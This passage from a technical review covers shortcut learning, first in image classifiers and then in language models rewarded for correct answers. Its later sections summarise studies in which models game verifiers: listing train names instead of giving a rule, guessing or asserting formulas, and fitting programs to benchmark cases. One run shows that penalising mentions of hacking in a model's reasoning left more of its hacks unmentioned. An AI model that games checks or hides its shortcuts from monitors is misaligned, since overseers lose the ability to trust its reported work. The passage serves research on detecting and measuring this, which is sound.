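The explanation that Barsbey and colleagues propose requires some training examples to conflict with the shortcut. Networks learn the shortcut first at any learning rate, but a high rate makes their outputs grow quickly, so they become very confident in their wrong answers on these examples. The conflicting examples then dominate the next updates. Suppose that aligned examples have a margin of k, conflicting ones have a margin of −k, and 2.5% of examples conflict. With the logistic loss from the two-weight model, conflicting examples supply 6.5% of the total push on the weights when k is 1, and 79% when k is 5. Consistent with this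 explanation, networks that at some point had a larger share of their loss on conflicting examples were later more accurate on the unbiased test data. This correlation doesn't rule out other causes.

The two-weight model shows the same thing. At a learning rate of 1, it needs 23 steps to classify every example correctly. At a rate of 4, the first step takes the margin on conflicting examples down to −14.2, but the model classifies them correctly by step 9. If no examples conflict, the learning rate doesn't change the balance between the features, because steps of any size move the shortcut's weight three times as far as the core weight.

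The lack of conflicting examples can therefore explain why a high learning rate would fail to help, but not why it would do harm. A higher rate may have the same effect as more training, since it moves the weights further in the same number of steps, and Suhail and Sethi also found that longer training increased reliance on the patch. They also measured reliance differently, by removing the patch, which takes a cue away, whereas a misleading colour points to a wrong answer.

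Neither study trained the same networks at the same rates while varying the share of conflicting examples from zero to 10%, which would test this explanation directly. So far, the evidence favours high rates when the training data contain some conflicting examples, but there is little evidence about data that contain none. Without conflicting examples, validation accuracy would not help in choosing the rate, because Suhail and Sethi's networks were almost perfect on test pictures that had the patch.

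Barsbey and colleagues also tested Puli and colleagues' suggestion that high learning rates help by making margins more equal. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, the average losses on aligned and conflicting examples were closer together at low rates, which counts against this explanation. The timing of the high rate also mattered. When they trained a ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs at a rate of 0.1 and then lowered it to 0.001, nearly all the effect on test accuracy was in place after 1,000 steps.

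### Batch size and gradient noise

Smaller batches make each step a noisier estimate of the best direction for the whole dataset. In the evolutionary game model of Li and colleagues, this noise favours the core feature. Each example in the model has a strategy, core or shortcut, and its payoff is the drop in its loss after an update. The strategy with the higher average payoff spreads among the examples, apart from occasional random switches.

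Once the network has largely learned the shortcut, the core strategy would work better if every example followed it. But if only a few examples do, an update computed from the whole dataset mostly reinforces the shortcut, so those few benefit little and the dataset stays stuck with the worse strategy. With small batches, several core-following examples sometimes land in the same batch by chance, and the update from that batch favours the core strategy. Those examples then benefit more, and the core strategy can spread. The proof that it wins in the long run requires a large enough dataset.

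Li and colleagues tested the model on a version of Colored MNIST with two classes, digits 0–4 and digits 5–9, in which colour matched the class 90% of the time. Colour explained 25.4% of the variation in the pixels, while digit class explained only 16.6%. Full-batch training and training in batches of 128 both fitted the training data perfectly. The gradients of the examples still clustered by colour at the end of full-batch training, but clustered by digit class at the end of training in batches of 128.

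Test accuracy was 97.10% with the full batch and 98.06% with small batches, which Li and colleagues take as further evidence that noise reduces the shortcut bias. This evidence is weak, because colour was just as informative in the test data as in training. Neither network was following colour alone, since even if every error fell on a picture whose colour and digit conflicted, they would have classified 71% and 81% of those pictures correctly. The stronger evidence is that a separate measure of shortcut bias, based on pairs of examples where colour and digit disagree, fell as they reduced the batch size. But a smaller batch also means more updates in each pass over the data, so part of the benefit may come from longer training rather than noise.

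Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, provide a test on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-18. Their worst-case accuracy compares only the two backgrounds, which hides the shortcut, because each background contains both aligned and conflicting pictures. Another of their measures is more useful here. It gives the difference in accuracy between the same kind of bird on water and on land, averaged over the two kinds:

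| Batch size | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (points) | 26.1 | 25.4 | 24.3 | 33.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 |

The largest batch did worst, as the theory suggests, but the trend is not smooth. Tan and colleagues advise spending less effort on batch size than on the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), because batch size had small and inconsistent effects across their seven datasets. On Waterbirds, however, this particular difference varied more with batch size than with the optimiser. Across optimisers, it ranged from 26.0 to 33.5 points.

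### Weight decay and training length

*Weight decay* penalizes large weights. Its importance for shortcuts first became clear in 2019, when Sagawa and colleagues found in their Waterbirds paper that training for the worst group helped large networks only with strong weight decay or early stopping. A large network can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so giving the worst group more weight changes little.

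Later papers on such methods treat weight decay as important but differ on how much to use. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which applies a related method to structured prediction, describes weight decay as contributing to the method's robustness and recommends values of roughly 0.05 to 0.15, with higher values often better when there are many groups or very small ones. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), the effect of weight decay on group DRO depended on the learning rate. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but reduced it from 58.3% to 49.3% at 0.001. The same change lowered accuracy at every learning rate for deep feature reweighting, a method that retrains only the last layer on balanced data.

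In ordinary training, weight decay can create reliance on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression where the label depends only on the core features, but the shortcut features correlate with them. Without weight decay and with enough data, regression gives the shortcut features almost no weight. Weight decay shifts some weight onto them, because two moderate weights on correlated features incur a smaller penalty than one large weight.

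A case with one feature of each kind makes this concrete. Let both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the label be the core feature plus noise. If τ is the effective strength of the penalty, the weights are

core weight = (1 + τ − ρ²) / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²)

shortcut weight = τρ / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²)

Bombari and Mondelli measure shortcut reliance by giving the model the shortcut part of one example with the core part of an unrelated one, and calculating the covariance between its output and the first example's label. Here that covariance is ρ times the shortcut weight. With ρ = 0.9:

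| Penalty τ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Covariance | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The covariance eventually falls because a strong penalty shrinks all the outputs. But the ratio of the weights keeps rising, so a very strong penalty would not fix a classifier's reliance on the shortcut, since only the sign of its output matters.

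Some penalty usually lowers the test loss by making the model less sensitive to label noise. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution loss lies in the range where the covariance still increases with the penalty, provided that there are many more training examples than input dimensions and that the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Someone who tunes weight decay on ordinary validation data will therefore choose a value that makes the model use the shortcut. A slightly weaker penalty would reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut but give a worse validation score.

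Turning off weight decay does not necessarily make a neural network rely less on shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli showed that a very wide network with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty, even if its own weight decay is zero. In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer network also still relied on the shortcut when weight decay was almost zero.

Deep networks don't always follow the linear theory. On Colored MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues raised a ResNet18's unbiased accuracy from about 92.2% to as much as 94.3% by adding weight decay to a high learning rate. A deep network can memorise individual conflicting examples, and weight decay may discourage this. That effect is absent from linear regression with more examples than input features.

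Longer training also has different effects in different datasets. In Li and colleagues' work on Colored MNIST, the network learned colour early and the digits only later, so stopping early would have left it relying on colour. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on the rare conflicting sentence pairs kept improving after average accuracy had levelled off. With Suhail and Sethi's patch, performance without the patch steadily worsened with longer training. When Barsbey and colleagues continued training after their networks had fitted all the examples, test accuracy hardly changed at low or high learning rates. These results make sense together if training reduces shortcut reliance only while the network still gets some conflicting examples wrong.

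### Model size, architecture and pretraining

Steinmann and colleagues suggest that larger networks may be more susceptible to shortcuts because they have more capacity to memorise the examples that lack the shortcut. But the effect of size depends on the other settings. On Double MNIST, the ResNet50's lowest accuracy was 43 points below that of the smaller ResNet18, while their highest accuracies were practically equal. A researcher who tested only one badly chosen learning rate could easily conclude that large networks are much more prone to shortcuts. On Colored MNIST, the ResNet50 remained about five points behind even at its best learning rate, but reached 93.1% with a different optimiser.

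*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) finds that larger models sometimes have lower worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning, but that scaling generally helps when combined with suitable pretraining and balanced classes.

Suhail and Sethi found that vision transformers relied on the patch most, fully connected networks less, and convolutional networks least. This ranking may be specific to their shortcut. The patch looked the same in every class and differed only in position, which is harder for a convolutional network to use because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture. A convolutional network would not have this disadvantage if the shortcut were a texture or a watermark.

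Tan and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised overall accuracy, especially on small datasets such as Waterbirds, but did not consistently narrow the differences between groups. Network depth had weak or inconsistent effects. They also tested large vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 without training them on the tasks. The average difference in accuracy between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points when LLaVA-1.6 was scaled from 7 to 34 billion parameters, but shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 points when Gemma 3 was scaled from 4 to 27 billion. Average accuracy rose in both families.

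On Waterbirds, the largest Qwen2.5-VL model had a difference of 6.0 points between the same kind of bird on the two backgrounds, compared with 33.5 for the tuned ResNet-18. This could be due to training data as well as size, since the ResNet-18 had trained on pictures in which the background nearly always matched the bird, and Qwen had not.

### What a search ends up choosing

A hyperparameter search compares combinations of settings by a single score, which may not reflect their effect on shortcut reliance. *Rank2Replace* gives an example with invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding a predictor that works equally well across several data sources. At a learning rate of 0.001, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 barely changed accuracy averaged over the groups (72.09% to 72.16%) but raised worst-group accuracy from 51.1% to 60.5%. The averages are so close that a search for the best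 one could select either setting by chance, and selecting zero weight decay would make the deployed model about nine points less accurate on its worst group.

Fixing the settings in advance at values that worked elsewhere is risky. The best weight decay for group DRO changed with the learning rate, and the best learning rate probably depends on how many training examples conflict with the shortcut. The best optimiser also changed with the dataset. In Tan and colleagues' tests, plain stochastic gradient descent narrowly had the smallest difference between groups with the same label on a CelebA task, but the second largest of four optimisers on Waterbirds.

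Tuning hyperparameters for worst-group performance works only with enough data. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) tested this on a task built so that the lowest total loss and the lowest worst-group loss required different solutions. With 26,000 training points, tuning for the worst group improved its results. With 260, one of the methods had a higher worst-group loss when tuned for the worst group than when tuned for total loss, because the estimate for the worst group was too noisy to guide the choice.

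## Language models rewarded or ranked by correct answers

Developers usually use accuracy to choose between trained classifiers. With language models, they often reward correct answers during training as well, then rank the finished models by correct answers on benchmarks. Both steps can favour shortcuts, because a correct answer earns full credit however the model arrived at it.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is a standard way to train language models on mathematics, logic and programming. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer. A program called a *verifier* checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution, and returns a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs that received a high reward. The verifier doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation.

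A simplified calculation shows when this favours a trick over the intended task. Suppose that a model attempts a problem many times. In a share q of the attempts it uses a trick that always passes the verifier. In the others it does the intended task and succeeds with probability s. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. A common training method reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average for that problem. For the trick, this difference is

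1 − (q + (1 − q)s) = (1 − q)(1 − s)

If the model uses the trick in 1% of its attempts, the trick's reward exceeds the model's average reward by 0.05 on a problem it can solve properly 95% of the time, and by 0.94 on one it can solve 5% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards the trick 19 times as strongly on the hard problem.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for such a trick in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars and their directions, and the model has to give a short rule that captures the pattern. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. One correct answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. On harder puzzles of this kind, some models listed the eastbound trains instead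 of giving a rule.

A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives each train in the puzzle the right direction will accept the list. Helff and colleagues therefore check every answer a second time, after renaming the trains and cars but leaving their colours and other attributes alone. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the two answers fare differently:

| Answer | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
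|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | Passes | Fails, because no train has these names |

They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. This is a counterfactual test, like adding a watermark to a picture of a carton, and needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning.

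The test detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by all its attributes and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass both checks, but it might be no more general than a list of names.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. The table shows some of the results. The last column adds the shortcuts to the properly solved puzzles, which gives the score that the simpler verifier would have reported:

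| Model | Shortcuts, all puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved properly | Hardest puzzles passing the simple check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |

On the hardest puzzles, the simple check would rank GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models, first and GPT-5 third. But Nano found a proper rule for only 3% of these puzzles, and its shortcuts passed the simple check on about three quarters of the rest. Choosing a model by this score would therefore be a much worse mistake than the classifier examples suggest.

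Shortcuts were much more common on difficult puzzles. The two harder levels accounted for 459 of the 500 shortcuts across all models. Nano produced most of the 500, but the other models showed the same pattern, with 128 shortcuts on the harder levels and 4 on the easier ones. This fits the calculation above, in which a shortcut gains most where attempts without one usually fail.

More reasoning effort, meaning more text written before answering, made GPT-5 Mini better at finding rules but more likely to list trains when it found none. Among the hardest puzzles it did not solve properly, it listed trains on none at low effort, about 9% at medium and about 42% at high. Longer reasoning may give the model more chances to discover that a list would pass.

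Some of the lists looked like rules. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several cars, which it then identified by name. Helff and colleagues consider this worrying because it suggests pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model phrased its list as a rule because the puzzle asked for one, but the outputs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

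### Does the training cause it?

Helff and colleagues class eight models as trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. None of the eight took any shortcuts. However, OpenAI does not publish how it trains its models, so the classification of the GPT models is a presumption, which weakens the comparison.

The three OLMo models have public training methods. Two of them were trained with verifiable rewards but took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained this way for longer, took 13. Training with verifiable rewards therefore doesn't always produce this shortcut, though more of it may make the shortcut more likely.

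Helff and colleagues got better evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles. One copy received its reward from the simple verifier and the other from the verifier that renames the trains, with everything else the same. They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout training, with a maximum reward of 10.

When the simple verifier supplied the reward, the scores from the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the simple verifier's score kept rising while the renaming verifier's score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. When the renaming verifier supplied the reward, the two scores stayed together throughout.

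This shows that the choice of verifier can determine whether a model learns to list the trains. The result also resembles early stopping in classifiers, because a developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward would keep the one that relied most on lists. But the experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or larger models.

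### Whether the written reasoning matters

Reading a language model's written reasoning can show whether it took a shortcut to its answer, but only if the answer depends on that reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding correct answers makes a model's answers depend on its reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 tasks such as geometry, small sudokus and matrix manipulation, and measured its reasoning before and after training.

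Their first measure, *causal importance*, cuts the reasoning off early and makes the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after writing k of the T tokens (short pieces of text) in its reasoning. Then

causal importance = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it, the causal importance is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, it is about 0.27, measured in bits.

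Their second measure, *sufficiency*, is whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. They delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the other model gives the same answer both times.

Training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

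Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the version that did not, but on the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning apparently contributed nothing to the answers on the first set of tasks.

A model that answers without relying on its written reasoning is not necessarily using a shortcut. It may be able to rotate a small matrix correctly in its internal calculations, and that skill would carry over to new matrices. Yu and colleagues describe the model as learning shortcuts on the matrix task, but neither of their measures tests whether its method fails when the puzzles change. Their result shows only that the written reasoning may reveal little about the model's method.

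Yu and colleagues raised both causal importance and sufficiency with two separate changes to the training. The first was to fine-tune the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model before the reinforcement learning. They did this for eight tasks where both measures had been near zero. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The second change was to add one of the two measures to the reward, which raised both and kept accuracy about the same.

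A model can game a measure that is added to its reward, for instance by copying the question into its reasoning to make the reasoning look sufficient. Yu and colleagues checked for this by also deleting paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

### Seeking the reward itself

A model that lists trains may have learned a trick for one kind of puzzle, or it may have learned a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a way to measure the general tendency.

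A model that seeks reward should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts to use them. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like list comprehensions and be trying to help them. To distinguish these motives, Højmark and colleagues make the model believe that the grader rewards one thing and that the users or developers want another, by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that present both beliefs as facts.

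They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. This suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general tendency to pursue reward, though the evidence comes from one run of one model. The interpretation also assumes that the documents changed the beliefs of early and late versions to a similar degree.

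Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Varied training might therefore make a model less likely to learn a shortcut specific to one task, such as listing trains, but more likely to look for whatever trick each new verifier allows.

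### Correct answers reached by guessing or search

Benchmarks often rank trained models by the share of final answers they get right. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how much of that share comes from what they call *solution hacking*. A solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the kind of reasoning the problem was meant to test with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a method. The same concern applies to models that answer questions about a picture without seeing it.

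They decide this with three questions:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
- Does it avoid the intended skill, as opposed to using that skill in an unusual way?
- Does the solution fail to establish the answer, showing only that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

In one example, the model had to find the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It presented a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then applied it to 1,038 without giving any argument that it holds in general.

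Ren and colleagues collected 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs in the relevant subject labelled each solution without knowing the result of an automatic check, and judged 35.2% to be hacks. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that the check had flagged, so this figure does not estimate how often the models hack.

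They used the labels to develop an automatic judge that takes a majority vote of the same three models. No model judges its own solutions, so when one of the three wrote a solution, the other two must agree before the judge flags it as a hack. The judge agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, which is modest because calling every solution clean would have given about 65%. It found 61% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

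Ren and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because the judge missed more hacks than it falsely reported. Their correction for how they drew the sample, calculated for an earlier version of the judge, supports this. It raised the estimated rate for the three models from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from about 13% to 22% in physics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry.

The rate of hacking rose steeply with difficulty. These rates cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers:

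| Problems | All models tested | Strongest current version of each family |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the researchers tested weaker models only on the harder problems. The low rate on textbook problems shows that the judge does not flag solutions indiscriminately.

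PHYBench is a hard physics benchmark, but its rate was only 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam, so difficulty is not the only influence. PHYBench's answers are usually formulas, which Ren and colleagues suggest are harder to guess and check than whole numbers and named objects, but they haven't tested this separately.

### When search is a legitimate method

Trying candidates is often a good way to solve a problem. Ren and colleagues accept this method if the search covers every possibility or if the final check is conclusive. They also accept the use of established theorems and numerical checks of an answer that the model has already derived. The same technique can therefore count as a hack in one solution but not in another.

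They illustrate this with two chemistry solutions. In one, the model had to identify a metal salt. It derived an equation relating the mass of the metal to the rest of the compound before trying iron, which fitted. The equation also ruled out the alternatives. In the other, the model recalled thallium sulfate and checked that it contains 81% metal, as the problem required. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it hadn't shown that its answer was the only one that fitted.

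Some of their other examples are more debatable. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tested primes near that value until it found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it from number theory. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. The same method would work for any six consecutive primes of that size.

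The search for the primes would still work if the data changed, unlike the shortcuts in the rest of the field. A formula extrapolated from three cases may well fail on a fourth, and a compound recalled from memory may well fail too. Whether the search should lose credit depends on the test's purpose. An examiner measuring skill in number theory has a reason to reject it, but someone who only needs the factors does not.

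Cases like the primes are probably a minority. Numerical search, enumeration and extrapolation from a pattern together made up about a quarter of the hacks in mathematics and at most 7% in physics and chemistry. Most hacks involved asserting a formula or guessing an answer, which are harder to defend as methods.

Forbidding shortcuts also helps show whether the models could have derived their answers. Ren and colleagues added prompt instructions that forbade guessing and unjustified search, and allowed the models to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version, accuracy on competition and frontier problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of problems answered correctly with a proper derivation fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had been taking shortcuts on problems they could solve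 properly, this share should have risen. It did rise on competition mathematics under a milder version, from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could have avoided some of the shortcuts on easier problems.

### A ranking that depends on the method

The share of problems with a correct and properly derived answer is the *derivation-adjusted accuracy*:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that are hacks)

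Ren and colleagues calculated it for eleven models on the competition and frontier problems. Some of the results are:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers that are hacks | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
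| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranks first by accuracy, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranks second. After the adjustment, Kimi-K3 ranks first, 1.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which drops to third. Ranking language models by accuracy can favour the one that relies more on shortcuts, just as choosing classifiers by validation accuracy can.

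The reversal is not strong evidence that Kimi-K3 is the better model. Each model contributed about 320 solutions, so a 3.7-point difference is about 12 problems, and the judge makes many mistakes. Kimi-K3 also gave no response to 7.2% of the problems. If the percentages exclude those problems, counting them as wrong would lower its adjusted accuracy to 38.7%, almost level with GPT-5.5. Gemini's position is also uncertain because only two judges assessed its solutions, and both had to agree.

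The adjustment hardly affects the comparison between strong and weak models. GPT-4.1 is last by either measure. It hacked most often, but only about 7% of its hacks led to a correct answer, compared with about 46% for GPT-5.5. Accuracy is therefore least reliable for choosing between strong models with similar scores, because a few points decide their order and their guesses are often right.

Ren and colleagues suspect that verifiable rewards cause solution hacking, since guessing and checking earns more reward on average than giving up, but they haven't tested this. In their comparison of successive versions, the rate of solution hacking mostly fell, whereas one might expect a steady increase if more training of this kind always made the problem worse. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. Claude Opus's rate fell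 from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Newer models may need fewer shortcuts because they can solve more of the problems.

### Programs kept for their measured speed

Selection can also happen many times within one task. In a growing number of systems, a language model proposes a program, and the system measures how well it performs and keeps it only if it beats the current best. The language model doesn't change. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied how this selection affects programs for graphics processors (GPUs).

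Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up programs for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Each task had a few measured cases, such as particular input sizes. A program's score was the geometric mean of its speeds on those cases, each as a fraction of the fastest speed the hardware allows, and a wrong result on any case made the score zero. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the surviving program once on a case that had not been used to select it.

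In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured cases. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out case. On that case, ten of the 16 programs were slower than the starting program, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong results.

One task was a step in a cryptographic proof, where a setting called the degree was 2 in every measured case. Opus wrote a fast method for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slower general method for other degrees. The program was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured cases, but 10% slower on the held-out case, which had degree 3. The instructions prohibited building values like the degree into the program. Opus followed the letter of this rule by having the program read the degree at run time and then choose a method.

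Programs could also fit the measured cases without checking for them, and reading the code for suspicious conditions would not reveal this. In another task, Opus rewrote a small routine that the program used three times in the measured cases but fifteen times in the held-out one. The new version doubled the speed in the measured cases, but in the held-out case it needed more fast memory than the chip had and ran at about a third of the original speed.

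The 30% includes two programs with nothing wrong with them, whose held-out cases already ran so close to the hardware's limit that no improvement could have shown up. But some of the 37 successes are misleading. The instructions for three tasks mentioned the held-out case by mistake, and four of the winning programs contained a special method for it. When Gallego repeated these tasks without mentioning the held-out case, such methods disappeared, and in one task the speed on that case dropped from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

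Most of the slower programs were slower by 12% or less, so the gain typically disappeared without a large slowdown. The results come from a single type of chip, with one run for each model and task. When Gallego repeated three of the runs, one of the gains on the measured cases did not recur. The degree-2 task again produced a program about 11% slower than the original on the held-out case, though in a different way.

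Gallego attributes the failures to selection pressure, since nobody told the models to exploit the benchmark. But selection can only keep what a model proposes, and these models knowingly proposed special cases. They also received the speed on each measured case after every round, so they could see where to specialise. The study didn't have the models propose programs without this feedback, so it doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of the models' own choices.

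A mathematical result in the same paper shows how little protection a few measured cases offer. Suppose that N cases are drawn at random, that scores have a range of B, and that the selection process reveals k bits of information about the results. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured score then exceeds the true average by no more than

B · √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

If each of ten rounds reveals only whether the new program beat the last, then k = 10. With three measured cases and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.33B, which is larger than the range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.1B would take about 530 cases.

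Measuring more cases would reduce this error, just as a larger validation set makes lucky scores less likely. But the bound assumes that the measured cases come from the same source as those the program will run on later. If all 530 cases had degree 2, a program could still be slow at degree 3.

### Penalising shortcuts in the written reasoning

If a model's reasoning openly mentions a shortcut, a developer could try to discourage the shortcut by lowering the reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that did this by accident. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures on *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in how a task assigns reward.

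During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11.2% to about 46% (1.26 × 36.4%) of the original total.

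In a comparable run where the process that set the reward no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less, but it is not evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase in reward hacking, which might have happened during training anyway.

A developer who chose the checkpoint whose reasoning mentioned shortcuts least often would have picked a late one from this run, when the model was taking more shortcuts and mentioning a smaller share of them.

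## How to choose a model when shortcuts are possible

Choosing well requires a score that, unlike plain validation accuracy, drops clearly when a model relies on the shortcut. This usually takes extra information, such as labels for the shortcut feature or data from a second source. The main options are:

| Rule | Information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-group accuracy | A label for the shortcut feature on every validation example | Very noisy when a group is small |
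| Highest accuracy on sources left out of training | Labelled data from several sources | Misses shortcuts that work in every source |
| Highest worst-class accuracy | Class labels | Often close to average accuracy |
| Highest accuracy in the worst inferred group | Class labels and a trained network | Fails if the inferred groups are too alike |
| Rebalance the data and skip the search | Class labels | Gives up what good tuning could add |

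### Worst-group accuracy

When group labels are available, the simplest rule is to pick the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Only the validation set needs the labels. For Waterbirds, that means recording the background of the 1,199 validation pictures, but not of the 4,795 training pictures.

Methods such as Just Train Twice (JTT) depend on this rule. JTT trains one network, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first got wrong are repeated a chosen number of times. Liu and colleagues point out that setting this number to one gives ordinary training, so a search that includes this setting should do at least as well as ordinary training if the validation set is large enough. This argument applies when the search selects models by worst-group accuracy. The length of the first network's training also matters. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well with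 40 to 60 passes over the data and worse outside that range.

Worst-group accuracy is noisy because it depends on few examples. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, its measured accuracy on n examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true accuracy of 80%, this is 8.9 points with 20 examples and 2.8 points with 200.

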